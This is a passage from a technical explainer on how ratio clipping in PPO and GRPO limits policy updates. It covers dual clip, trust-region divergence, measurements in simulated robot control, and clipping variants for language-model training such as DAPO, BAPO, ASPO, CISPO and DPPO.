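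Some later methods push an action back when it has moved too far, which clipping does not do. *Simple Policy Optimization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the clip with a quadratic penalty, so each sample's gradient gets a continuous weight instead of being either kept or zeroed. For an action that has moved in its favoured direction, the weight is 1 − |r − 1|/ε. At a ratio of 1.5 and ε = 0.2 this is −1.5, so the sample pushes its action back towards the range. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of penalty but measures the change in probability instead of the ratio. If the probability of asking rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the ratio is again 1.5, but with a threshold of 0.2 the weight is 0.5, so the sample still pushes its action outwards at half strength.

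### Negative advantage and a very large ratio

In the last row of the table, the gradient grows with the ratio, and clipping does not limit it. With an advantage of −0.2 and a ratio of 10, the product rA is −2, ten times its size at the start of the update. An action with an old probability of 0.001 could reach a ratio of 1,000.

The sample's own gradient lowers the probability, so something else must have raised it. In GRPO, a wrong answer's negative advantage also applies to its sound steps, and correct answers that contain the same steps raise their probability. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) argues that PPO is less exposed to this because its critic judges tokens individually. The probability can also have risen because the policy has changed since an old sample was generated. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Liu and colleagues,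 2019) describes training agents for the video game *Honor of Kings* on 600,000 processor cores, using samples from many policies that could differ considerably from the current one.

Their remedy, dual clip, adds a floor to the objective when the advantage is negative:

$$\max\left(\min\left(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right),\ cA\right), \qquad c > 1$$

With c = 3, an advantage of −0.2 and a ratio of 10, the inner minimum is −2 and the floor is −0.6. The larger of the two is the floor, which is constant, so the sample contributes no gradient. The same is true whenever this sample's ratio exceeds 3.

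Limiting the gradient norm is a poor substitute for dual clip because it shrinks the gradient of the whole minibatch, so one extreme sample can still determine most of the direction while the others lose influence. Dual clip's decision to ignore the sample is sensible if the ratio is high because of a numerical error, but if the action really has become ten times more likely, it removes a gradient that would have lowered the action's probability.

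### When the sampled ratio stays in range

Even if every sampled ratio respects the range, the policy can change a lot. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.90 and 0.10, and the batch contains only the common one, with a negative advantage. The sample stays on until its ratio reaches 0.8, which is a probability of 0.72. Its only rival then has a probability of 0.28, a ratio of 2.8. The KL divergence is

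$$0.90 \ln\frac{0.90}{0.72} + 0.10 \ln\frac{0.10}{0.28} \approx 0.098$$

or about ten times the limit of 0.01 nats in the original TRPO experiments. That limit would have stopped the fall near 0.85. The change also exceeds the looser limit of 0.07 that Engstrom and colleagues used for TRPO on a simulated humanoid.

With ε = 0.2, an update can still change some actions' probabilities by far more than 20%. Here the sampled action's probability falls by 20%, but its rival's rises by 180%. Yao and colleagues give a more lopsided case, in which a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio is 0.81, still within the clipping range, but the combined probability of all other tokens rises twentyfold and the divergence reaches 0.18 nats.

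Wang and colleagues proved that the divergence has no upper limit when there are three or more actions. Suppose the probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and only the first action is in the batch. Its probability can stay at 0.90 while the second action's falls to one in a million and the third's rises to make up the difference. The sampled ratio is then 1, but the divergence is 0.51 nats, and it grows without bound as the second action's probability approaches zero.

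Xie and colleagues object that this theorem concerns an extreme case with a single data point. They argue that over a large enough batch, keeping the ratios within the range would also limit the average total variation, to at most 0.1 when ε = 0.2. That is correct if the ratios stay in range, but clipping doesn't ensure that they do. A language model also chooses from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens and usually samples only one at each position in an answer, so the objective leaves out most of the distribution at that position.

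### From tokens to whole answers

PPO and GRPO clip each token's ratio separately, but the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 100 tokens has a ratio of 1.2, the answer becomes 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 80 million, times as likely. The only cap is that no probability can exceed 1. An answer whose 100 tokens each start at a probability of 5/6 has a probability of about one in 83 million. Going from 5/6 to 1 is a ratio of exactly 1.2, so the answer could become certain without any ratio leaving the clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. Many tokens in ordinary text start close to 1 and have less room to rise, but 25 uncertain tokens at a ratio of 1.2 still multiply the answer's probability by about 95. If 100 tokens each have a ratio of 0.8, the answer becomes about five billion times less likely.

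*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point with a product of 10⁵⁰, which takes 632 tokens at a ratio of 1.2. It contrasts GRPO with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which clips the geometric mean of an answer's token ratios once. The guide describes GSPO as guaranteeing a bounded change for the whole answer, but that bound can be very loose. With ε at 0.2, as in the guide's sample configuration, the geometric mean can reach 1.2 before it is clipped, which over 100 tokens is again a factor of 80 million. Keeping a 100-token answer within a factor of 1.2 would take an ε of about 0.0018. Even then, GSPO's clip, like PPO's, only removes the gradient that would move the ratio further past the limit, and does not bring the ratio back.

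Early changes also alter the text that later tokens follow. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bounds the resulting error in the surrogate for an answer of 4,096 tokens with a maximum reward of 1. If the KL divergence is at most 0.0001 nats at every token, the classical bound is 1,677. The paper's tightest bounds are 4.1 and 8.2, depending on the assumptions about total variation, and both still exceed the maximum reward.

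They propose excluding an entire answer from the gradient if the divergence at any of its tokens passes a threshold. They object to excluding single tokens because this removes terms from the loss but leaves the two policies as far apart as before. Excluding whole answers doesn't bring the policies closer either.

### The computations behind a clipped sample

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient, starts from the log-probability of the sampled action and works back through every layer of the network. The factor mrA multiplies the whole result, so when m is 0, the sample adds nothing to any parameter's gradient.

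Suppose a model asks a clarifying question partly because one circuit detects ambiguity and partly because another favours short replies. If the question is rewarded, its gradient can strengthen both circuits while its probability ratio is within the clipping range. Once the ratio rises above that range, the gradient is zero for both. Clipping can't block the gradient only to the circuit that favours short replies, and it doesn't measure how much either circuit has changed.

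After clipping zeroes one sample's gradient, other samples can still change the same circuits. If short replies also do better than expected on other prompts, and those samples are still within the clipping range, they continue to strengthen the preference for short replies. That can make asking more likely on the first prompt, even though its own sample no longer contributes. Within one update, a computation shared by many kinds of samples could therefore keep growing after a more specialised one has stopped. The chain rule establishes only that this can happen, so it is a conjecture that it favours broad habits over specific skills in real networks.

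In a language model, a clipped token's probability can still change because of other tokens in the same answer. Each token's probability depends on the network's internal activity at earlier positions. If clipping has zeroed the gradient from the fifth token but not the sixth, the sixth token's gradient still passes back through those earlier positions and can strengthen or weaken some of the circuits that produced the fifth.

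*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) introduces a variant of PPO that keeps a gradient from samples outside the range, so the model can still learn from them. Under ordinary clipping, that gradient is lost only until the end of the update. In the next batch, the same action starts again at a ratio of 1, and if it still does better than expected, training resumes strengthening whatever produces it.

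## Measurements in simulated control of how far the policy moves

Hand calculation shows that ratios can leave the clipping range, but not how often they do in a real run. Most of the measurements come from simulated control, where a policy drives the joints of a simulated robot and usually earns reward for moving forward without falling. Between 2017 and 2022, several groups used such tasks to test the belief, which had spread with PPO, that clipping enforces a trust region.

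The actions here are real numbers instead of tokens. For each joint, the policy outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian (bell curve) and samples an action from it, so the importance ratio compares two probability densities. Unlike a token's ratio, which can't exceed 1 divided by the token's old probability, a density ratio has no such limit.

### The original comparison

The PPO paper compared rewards and did not track how far the policies moved over training. Schulman and colleagues reported average scores of −0.39 without a clip or penalty, 0.82 with the best clip setting and 0.74 with the best adaptive KL penalty, on a scale where a random policy scores 0.

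The negative score comes from one task, a two-legged runner called half cheetah. An average of −0.39 over seven tasks is a total of −2.7, so if the other six did no worse than random, half cheetah scored −2.7 or lower. The average therefore reflects one very low score and doesn't show how the unclipped objective did on the other tasks. Schulman and colleagues also tuned only the strength of the clip or penalty and used the same other settings, including the learning rate, for every version. That puts the unclipped objective at a disadvantage if it needs smaller steps.

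### Large ratios, small average divergence

Engstrom and colleagues measured the distance between successive policies on Humanoid-v2, a simulated humanoid. They compared TRPO, full PPO as OpenAI's code implements it, and a minimal PPO that keeps the clip but omits the code's undocumented extras. In both versions of PPO, the largest ratio consistently exceeded the clip limit, but the mean KL divergence stayed low compared with the limit of 0.07 nats they set for TRPO. TRPO's ratios also went outside the clip range.

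Repeating the measurements on held-out episodes, which the update had not used, gave nearly the same results. The low divergence is therefore not an artefact of measuring on the training samples. But the held-out episodes came from the same task, so their states resemble those in training.

In minimal PPO the mean divergence rose as training went on, while in full PPO it peaked about halfway through and then fell. Both versions use the same clip, so something else must cause the difference. The learning-rate schedule is an obvious candidate, though Engstrom and colleagues didn't isolate its effect.

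Wang and colleagues ran PPO with ε = 0.2 on six tasks, ten times each, and measured the ratios at the end of every update. On three of the tasks, over 30% of the ratios were outside the clipping range. The largest ratio passed 4 on all six, and the largest KL divergence in any sampled state grew over training. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (Sun, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) reports ratios from about 0.007 to 4.5 on Ant, a four-legged robot, even with a narrower clip (ε = 0.1) and a learning rate that fell steadily to zero. The ratios grew further when PPO made more passes over each batch.

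These findings are consistent, because an update can have a low average divergence and still put many ratios outside the range. Suppose an update shifts a Gaussian policy by 0.2 standard deviations in every state and leaves its spread unchanged. The KL divergence is then 0.2²/2 = 0.02 nats everywhere, and about 31% of the sampled ratios fall outside 0.8 to 1.2. With a larger shift that gives 0.07 nats, the share is 59%, which explains why TRPO's ratios left the range too. On a humanoid with 17 controls, a total shift of 0.2 standard deviations could mean moving each control by about 5% of a standard deviation.

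The same uniform shift of 0.02 nats does not explain the extreme ratios, because a batch of 2,048 samples would then typically have ratios between about 0.5 and 1.9. Ratios of 0.007 or above 4 suggest that the policy changed much more in some states than in others, as does the growing maximum divergence that Wang and colleagues measured.

### Implementation details and the choice of algorithm

OpenAI's PPO code contains nine additions that the PPO paper omits or barely mentions. They include dividing rewards by a running standard deviation, normalising the robot's observations, initialising the network's weights in a particular way and, on some tasks, lowering the learning rate during training. Engstrom and colleagues added settings like these to TRPO to make TRPO+, and also ran PPO without clipping. Each entry in the table is the average reward over at least 80 trained agents.

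| Algorithm | Clip | Added settings | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Standard | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| Minimal PPO | Yes | None | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO without clipping | No | Chosen by search | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | No | None | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO+ | No | Chosen by search | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

The added settings raised PPO's reward by 132 to 557 points, depending on the task, and TRPO's by 259 to 444. Switching between PPO and TRPO while keeping the settings on or off changed the reward by 47 to 242 points. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the settings matter more than the choice of algorithm and account for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO.

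The second conclusion is well supported, since TRPO+ beats standard PPO on Humanoid and comes close on Hopper. The first is less clear on Humanoid, where TRPO+ leads PPO by 224 points and the settings add only 132 points to PPO's score. TRPO+ also had a wider search over its settings, so some of its lead may come from tuning.

In a separate experiment on Walker2d and Humanoid, Engstrom and colleagues trained PPO with all 16 combinations of four of the additions. Reward scaling, network initialisation and the falling learning rate were each necessary for the highest rewards they found. None of the three appears in the clipped objective, but the learning rate directly affects how far each gradient step moves the policy.

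### PPO without clipping

In Engstrom and colleagues' experiments, PPO without the clip did slightly better than full PPO on Humanoid, 6% worse on Hopper and 13% worse on Walker2d. But its best learning rates were 5 to 7.5 times lower than full PPO's. Minimal PPO, which keeps the clip, also did best at lower learning rates than full PPO, so the clip may be only part of the reason full PPO can take larger steps.

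In *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) measured how far a policy moves without clipping. They removed the ratio clip, a similar clip on the critic's error and the limit on the gradient norm, then trained 30 times on each of eight tasks. Each update took 320 gradient steps on a batch of 2,048 samples. At a learning rate of 0.00008, compared with 0.0003 for PPO, the mean KL divergence stayed small throughout training on all eight tasks.

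If Adam moved a parameter by the full learning rate in the same direction at all 320 steps, the parameter would change by 0.096 at PPO's rate and by 0.026 at the lower one. Real steps partly cancel, but the policy can still move much less within one update at the lower rate, which may be why the learning rate matters so much.

The number of passes over each batch also matters. Garg and colleagues trained without clipping and raised the number from 10 to 20 and then to 30. Rewards fell, and training became unstable at 30 passes, even though mean divergence stayed small. A small average divergence therefore doesn't ensure that training goes well. With even more passes, successive policies often diverged.

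Wang and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that the clip is "critical and indispensable". When they widened its range to ε = 0.6, training failed on all their simulated robot tasks, and the largest KL divergence in a sampled state could reach 40 nats. A2C, an older algorithm with no importance ratio or clip, also failed. But they list the same learning rate of 0.0003 for PPO and its variants, nearly four times the rate at which Garg and colleagues' unclipped policy stayed close to the old one. A2C also differs from PPO in other ways besides having no clip.

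These results would be consistent with each other if the clip lets training tolerate larger steps, or more of them, on the same batch. When the steps are small and the passes few enough, the policy stays close to the old one on average even without the clip. At a learning rate chosen for clipped PPO, removing or loosening the clip can make training fail badly, which would also explain the half-cheetah failure in the original paper. No experiment here varied the learning rate, the number of passes and the clip together, so it is uncertain how much each contributes.

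### Removing outliers

Garg and colleagues propose that clipping helps mainly by removing outliers from the gradient. As the policy moves away from the one that generated the batch, a few samples acquire very large ratios and can dominate the average. For a Gaussian policy, this happens when its spread grows during the update. If the standard deviation grows from σ_old to σ_new, the probability of a ratio above t falls off roughly as

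$$t^{-k}, \qquad k = \frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2 - \sigma_{\text{old}}^2}$$

When k is 2 or less, the ratios have infinite variance, so a gradient average based on them becomes extremely noisy. This happens only if the standard deviation grows by at least about 41% in one update, but a smaller increase still produces more extreme ratios than a shift of the mean alone.

To test their explanation, Garg and colleagues left all three clips off and split each minibatch into eight blocks. They computed a gradient for each block and, instead of averaging the eight gradients, used their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A single block with an extreme gradient has little influence on this median. The change significantly improved rewards on seven of the eight tasks and brought them close to those of standard PPO.

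This version never clips or penalises a ratio, so its success is evidence that removing outliers can provide much of the clip's benefit to reward. But it used a low learning rate, 0.00008, at which the policy already stayed close without clipping, so the experiment doesn't show that a robust average would be enough at PPO's usual rate.

### Pushing the policy back

Wang and colleagues' first remedy, rollback, reverses a sample's gradient where clipping would set it to zero. For a sample with an advantage of +1, a ratio of 1.5 and ε = 0.2, ordinary clipping holds the objective at 1.2. With a rollback strength of 0.3, the objective is 1.11 and falls by 0.03 for each further 0.1 increase in the ratio, so lowering the ratio raises the objective.

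Rollback reduced both the share of ratios outside the range and the largest ratios. Average reward rose from 3,276 to 3,850 on Walker2d and from 6,621 to 7,344 on Humanoid, though it fell on Reacher, a two-joint arm. Rollback did not significantly improve results on Atari games. Wang and colleagues suspect that a stricter ratio limit made it harder to learn good actions that were rare at the start.

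Their second remedy removes a sample's gradient when the KL divergence in that state, rather than the ratio, passes a threshold. The resulting policies had markedly higher entropy than ratio-clipped ones on all six tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the ratio clip, which lets the probabilities of already likely actions change more than those of unlikely ones.

This is early evidence that the choice of limit can affect which behaviours the policy keeps, as well as how fast it moves. It isn't conclusive, because Wang and colleagues chose the thresholds separately and did not match the total policy movement across methods. Some of the difference in entropy could come from one method allowing larger changes than the other.

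Truly PPO combines the KL test with a KL penalty that applies beyond the threshold. Its average reward was 25% higher than PPO's on Walker2d and 15% higher on Hopper, but 6% lower on Swimmer.

Simple Policy Optimization, a more recent remedy of this kind, replaces the clip with a quadratic penalty. Xie and colleagues report that it outperforms PPO, especially when training deep networks. They argue that PPO often needs early stopping or an adaptive learning rate because clipped samples provide no corrective gradient.

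### Stopping early

Sun and colleagues' method, Early Stopping Policy Optimization (ESPO), uses the unclipped surrogate and limits the number of passes over the batch instead. After each pass, it estimates how far the ratios are from 1 on average and ends the update if the result exceeds 0.25, which corresponds to an average total variation of 0.125. ESPO allows at most 20 passes. It doesn't undo the pass that crossed the threshold, so an update can still overshoot.

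In five runs per task, ESPO clearly outperformed clipped PPO on Ant, Walker2d and two humanoid tasks, and it kept the ratios much closer to 1. Sun and colleagues also tested clipped PPO with a stopping rule from OpenAI's Spinning Up code, based on an estimated KL divergence of 0.01. Adding the rule greatly improved PPO's rewards on four tasks, including Ant. On those tasks, clipping alone had let the policy move too far, even with a falling learning rate.

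How PPO compares with ESPO depends partly on how noisy the gradients are. When ten parallel workers collected data and averaged their gradients, PPO improved significantly on Ant and both humanoid tasks. On Ant, PPO with ten workers did better than ESPO with one worker and about as well as ESPO with ten.

Sun and colleagues also compared stopping rules without the clip. For a uniform shift of a Gaussian policy, an average ratio deviation of 0.25 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 0.05 nats, so rules with those two thresholds would stop such a shift at about the same point. But in the experiments, the runs that stopped at 0.05 nats had much smaller ratio deviations. Large changes in a few states could explain this, because they raise the KL divergence more than the average ratio deviation. Sun and colleagues similarly suggest that their own rule spreads the change more evenly across samples.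 Runs with their rule also earned higher rewards.

### From robots to language models

The original PPO experiments used robot policies with two hidden layers of 64 units, as did Engstrom et al. and Sun et al. Such a network has about 5,000 parameters for Hopper and 29,000 for Humanoid, whereas language models have billions. The learning rates and numbers of passes over the data that kept these policies close to the previous policy therefore don't carry over directly to language models.

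Each robot policy also starts from random weights and learns a single task, whereas a language model starts reinforcement learning with a wide range of behaviours, and training on one kind of prompt can alter its responses to others. The robot studies measured divergence only in states from the task being trained, so a small average divergence there is no evidence that the policy changed little elsewhere.

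## Language-model experiments on which behaviours clipping favours

The robot experiments suggested that a ratio limit hinders the learning of good actions that start out rare. Language models are a better test of this because their next-token probabilities range from almost 1 to less than one in a million, and training may need to make an unlikely token common.

### Rare and common tokens under a ratio cap

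The table treats the clip as an exact cap on how much more likely a sampled token can become in one update. The real clip only removes the sample's own contribution to the gradient beyond that point. The table uses ε = 0.2 and takes the added probability from all other tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

| Old probability | Highest new probability | Gain | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
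| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.00018 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.0020 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Multiplying a token's probability by 1.2 produces about a thousand times less KL divergence when the old probability is 0.01 than when it is 0.8. A ratio cap is therefore strictest where the policy as a whole would barely change. A cap of 1.2 has no effect when the old probability is above 0.833, because 1.2 times that probability is more than 1.

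A token with probability 0.01 needs 22 updates to pass 0.5 if each update multiplies its probability by the upper clipping bound of 1.2. It needs 16 if the bound is 1.28, and 10 if each update is instead limited to a KL divergence of 0.01 nats.

A token's probability can fall faster than it can rise. With a lower clipping bound of 0.8, a token with probability 0.99 can drop below 0.5 in four updates, and the probability it loses goes to other tokens. A rare token's probability can therefore rise quickly when training penalises a common alternative, even though it rises slowly when training rewards the rare token directly.

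### Raising the upper bound

*DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, applied this arithmetic to a full-scale run. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems with 16 gradient steps per batch and no reference penalty. With ordinary GRPO, entropy fell quickly and the answers in some groups became nearly identical. Such groups also slow learning, because their advantages are often zero.

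"DAPO: An Open-Source LLM Reinforcement Learning System at Scale" raises the upper clipping bound on the importance ratio from 1.2 to 1.28, a change called Clip-Higher. Entropy then stayed higher and the answers became more varied. The lower bound stays at 0.8 because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero.

Adding Clip-Higher to a run that already ignored truncated answers raised accuracy only slightly, from 36% to 38% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. The whole recipe raised the score from 30% to 50%, and the largest single gain, from 42% to 50%, came from discarding prompts on which every answer was right or every answer was wrong. Two points is about 0.6 of a problem, and each stage has only one reported score, with no spread across repeated runs, so the entropy curves are better evidence than the scores that the bound matters.

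The tokens that crossed the upper bound had an average probability below 0.2. *DAPO* cites this as support for the claim that clipping holds back exploration. The low average is partly a result of arithmetic, though, since a token that starts above 0.833 can't cross a bound of 1.2 without its probability exceeding 1.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), which describes much longer training runs, also reports that a higher upper bound helps retain entropy. Those runs used DAPO's prompt filtering too.

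### The entropy effect of each bound

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, examined the two clipping bounds separately and found that clipping at the upper bound lowers entropy, while clipping at the lower bound raises it.

A policy that gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01 has an entropy of 0.056 nats. If a reward would double the rare token's probability, entropy would rise to 0.098, but an upper bound of 0.012 on that probability limits the spread of the distribution and holds entropy to 0.065. If a penalty would halve the rare token's probability, entropy would fall to 0.031, but a lower bound of 0.008 helps keep the token from vanishing and holds entropy at 0.047. Each bound mostly affects rare tokens, because the dominant token's probability can hardly rise.

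The result depends on the model usually giving one token most of the probability. Park and colleagues found that in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. Clipping had no consistent effect on entropy in a model with untrained weights, which spreads its probability almost evenly across tokens.

Their cleanest test used a matched comparison. After one ordinary gradient step, they copied the model together with the optimizer's internal state. Each copy then took a second step on the same data with neither bound, one bound or both. They measured entropy afterwards on the same texts:

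- The upper bound lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats, whether or not the lower bound was on.
- The lower bound raised it by about 0.0006 nats, again regardless of the other.
- Both together lowered it by about 0.0009 nats compared with neither.

Those are changes from a single gradient step. They could add up to a large difference over hundreds of steps, but not at a constant rate, because the shares of clipped tokens and the policy keep changing.

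Park and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, with three runs for each setting. In the table, pass@32 is the percentage of problems that at least one of 32 attempts solves, and mean@32 is the average accuracy of those attempts. Both are averaged over four benchmarks.

| Clipping | Average pass@32 | Average mean@32 | AIME 2024 pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bounds, ε = 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 1.0 | 26.3 ± 4.4 |
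| No lower bound | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 35.6 ± 1.8 | 24.9 ± 7.0 |
| No upper bound | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 3.1 | 38.2 ± 2.5 |

Without the upper bound, the model solved more problems at least once but was no more accurate on average. This suggests that the upper bound may remove some less common ways of reaching an answer. The drop without the lower bound was within the spread between runs. In a further search that tested 15 pairs of bounds on grade-school mathematics, entropy correlated strongly with pass@32 but showed no clear relation to average accuracy.

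Entropy also fell in the runs with no upper bound, but more slowly. Training on real rewards suppresses wrong approaches, which narrows the policy regardless of clipping. In Rad and colleagues' calculation, too, the small-step model concentrated on the most likely correct approach without any clipping.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *BAPO*, derived a rule that covers both sources of narrowing. For a small learning rate η, the change in a policy's entropy is approximately

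$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}\left(\log p(a),\ mA\right)$$

where m is again 0 for a clipped token and 1 otherwise. Entropy falls when training rewards likely tokens or penalises unlikely ones, and it rises when training rewards unlikely tokens or penalises likely ones. Symmetric clipping removes many rewarded, unlikely tokens from the sum, so it removes many of the terms that would have raised entropy.

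Xi and colleagues found that raising only the upper bound improved performance and stopped entropy from declining, while loosening only the lower bound worsened performance and made entropy collapse faster. These results agree with the directions of effect that Park and colleagues found and with DAPO's choice to leave the lower bound unchanged.

### The ratio as a weight on unclipped tokens

The ratio favours some tokens even without clipping. Inside the clipping range, the gradient of a token's log-probability is weighted in proportion to its ratio, so if two rewarded tokens have equal advantages, one with a ratio of 1.2 gets 1.5 times the weight of one with a ratio of 0.8.

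Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* that weighting each token's gradient by its importance ratio is a mistake in GRPO. All tokens in an answer share one advantage, so the ratio is the main difference between their weights. Tokens whose probability has already risen get larger gradients, while rewarded tokens whose probability has fallen get smaller ones. In their example, a rewarded token whose probability has dropped from 0.9 to 0.1 during the update gets a weight of 1/9, although it needs the largest increase.

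In one run, setting every ratio weight in GRPO to 1 while keeping the clip gave comparable final accuracy, but entropy fell more slowly, and repetition and divergence from the reference model grew less. In another run, giving every token of a rewarded answer that answer's average ratio also slowed the loss of entropy, and accuracy improved over ordinary GRPO.

Asymmetric Importance Sampling Policy Optimization (ASPO) inverts the importance weight for rewarded tokens. A token with a ratio of 0.8 gets a weight of 1.25, and one with a ratio of 1.2 gets 0.83. ASPO also limits extreme weights, and the clip still removes rewarded tokens whose ratio is above the upper bound. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose in all four models trained with ASPO.

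| Model | Before training | GRPO | ASPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 46.8 | 53.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3 | 61.6 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.7 | 63.3 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 53.3 | 68.8 | 71.8 |

On coding problems, ASPO beat GRPO with both models, by 4.2 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 2.9 with Qwen3-4B. The comparison includes no repeated training runs, so it can't show how much of each gain is due to chance.

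Wang and colleagues' explanation is less certain than their results. If a token has become 1.2 times as likely, a fresh batch would contain 1.2 times as many copies of it, and their combined effect on the update would be 1.2 times as large. The ratio reproduces that effect on an old batch. Policy-gradient training in general therefore favours likely tokens, and ASPO deliberately departs from it. The average ratio of a whole answer was also very close to 1, at about 1.0004, and was slightly higher for rewarded answers than for penalised ones. Wang and colleagues reply that tiny differences accumulate over many tokens and updates. The controlled runs support an effect of this kind, but they don't show which tokens are responsible.

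### When penalised answers dominate

Xi and colleagues report a different imbalance. In their runs, tokens from penalised answers outnumbered those from rewarded ones and contributed more to the loss. They attribute this to the model's longer answers on hard problems, where it fails more often, and to its failure on most problems early in training.

Answer length matters here because GRPO's advantages within a group sum to zero. If two of eight answers are correct, those two have a combined advantage of +3.46 and the six wrong answers have a combined advantage of −3.46. When all answers are the same length, the correct and wrong answers have equal total weight. If the wrong answers are 50% longer and every token counts equally, their total weight is 1.5 times that of the correct answers. Original GRPO averages over each answer's tokens first, which removes this effect.

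According to Xi and colleagues, too many penalties can also suppress neutral or correct steps inside wrong answers. Raising the upper bound lets in more rewarded tokens but leaves the penalties in place, so their method, BAPO, also raises the lower bound to exclude more penalised tokens. It adjusts both bounds for each batch until rewarded tokens supply a chosen share of the loss.

BAPO outperformed ordinary GRPO and Clip-Higher at several levels of staleness. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 87.1% on AIME 2024 and 80.0% on AIME 2025, above several well-known models of the time. Those models also differed from it in training data and starting point, so the tests against GRPO are better evidence about the effect of clipping.

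Xi and colleagues' findings are compatible with Wang and colleagues' criticism, in the ASPO paper, that GRPO favours rewarded answers. Wang and colleagues compare the weight per token, which is slightly higher for rewarded answers, while Xi and colleagues add up the contributions of all tokens.

### Replacing the ratio test

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), from the Chinese AI company MiniMax, introduces Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization (CISPO), which caps the ratio used as a weight but keeps every token's gradient. With a cap of 1.28, for example, a rewarded token at a ratio of 3 gets a weight of 1.28, whereas PPO would give it zero. Lambert describes this as a trade between bias and variance, because the capped weight no longer fully corrects for the sample coming from an older policy, but it prevents any single token from dominating the update.

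MiniMax's developers tried raising the upper bound and found it less effective in their setup, which took 16 rounds of updates per batch. DAPO's runs also took 16 gradient steps per batch, so that number alone doesn't explain why the two teams' results differed.

There is little evidence on which words clipping removes. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) repeats a finding from earlier work that a tight bound often hinders connecting words such as "therefore" and "but", but it gives no counts and warns that the effect may vary with model size. Measurements of token probability are more informative. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that clipped tokens typically had a probability below 0.15 and often came at positions where the model's next-token prediction was uncertain. Xi and colleagues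 also found that the most extreme ratios were on unlikely tokens.

Qi and colleagues conclude that the ratio is the wrong thing to test. Their alternative, Divergence PPO (DPPO), estimates how far the whole next-token distribution has moved. It removes a sample's gradient only if that distance exceeds a threshold and the sample would push the ratio further from 1. The simplest version groups together all tokens except the sampled one, so the total variation is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. With a threshold of 0.15, a token's probability could rise from 0.01 to 0.16 in one update and pass 0.5 in four, compared with 22 updates under the ratio cap. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80, which PPO's clip permits, would exceed the threshold.

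Before testing DPPO, Qi and colleagues removed the clip only for tokens whose old probability was below 0.1, in a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. Training became substantially more efficient. They then loosened one bound at a time for these tokens:

- Removing only the upper bound kept entropy high but brought no significant gain in efficiency.
- Loosening only the lower bound made early learning much faster, until entropy collapsed and reward fell.
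- Loosening both gave fast and stable learning.

This complicates DAPO's account, because removing the upper bound for rare tokens should have helped more if that bound were the main obstacle to learning. In this experiment, the faster start came from letting training lower the probabilities of rare, penalised tokens further, while the looser upper bound seems to have helped by preserving entropy. The baseline already used an upper bound of 1.28, which may have left less to gain from raising it. By contrast, Xi and colleagues found that a looser lower bound hurt performance, but they loosened it for all tokens.

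Qi and colleagues compared DPPO with CISPO and with GRPO using Clip-Higher in five configurations, based on Qwen3 models with 8 or 30 billion parameters. They trained on about 13,000 mathematics problems and evaluated on AIME 2024 and 2025. DPPO learned faster and reached higher final scores, while the other methods often became unstable or collapsed. A version of DPPO that tracked the 20 most likely tokens did about as well as the simple version. DPPO also raised reward faster than GRPO in two experiments on open-ended alignment data, with Gemma-2-9B and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The scores in those two experiments came from a learned reward model, so a higher reward is weaker evidence of better answers than a solved mathematics problem.

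CISPO's failures in these tests suggest that keeping every gradient can destabilise training. In a smaller experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, CISPO and an unclipped method both collapsed. Blocking updates on penalised tokens whose probability had already fallen by more than 0.5 was enough to stabilise the unclipped method, although these were at most 0.5% of updates. An ordinary clip would have blocked them too, because a token whose probability falls by more than 0.5 must have a ratio below 0.5. So this result supports limiting large falls in probability, but it doesn't show that DPPO's test is better than PPO's.

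Later work has softened DPPO's threshold: Yao and colleagues' quadratic penalty replaces the sudden cut-off with a gradual one.

### How often the clip acts

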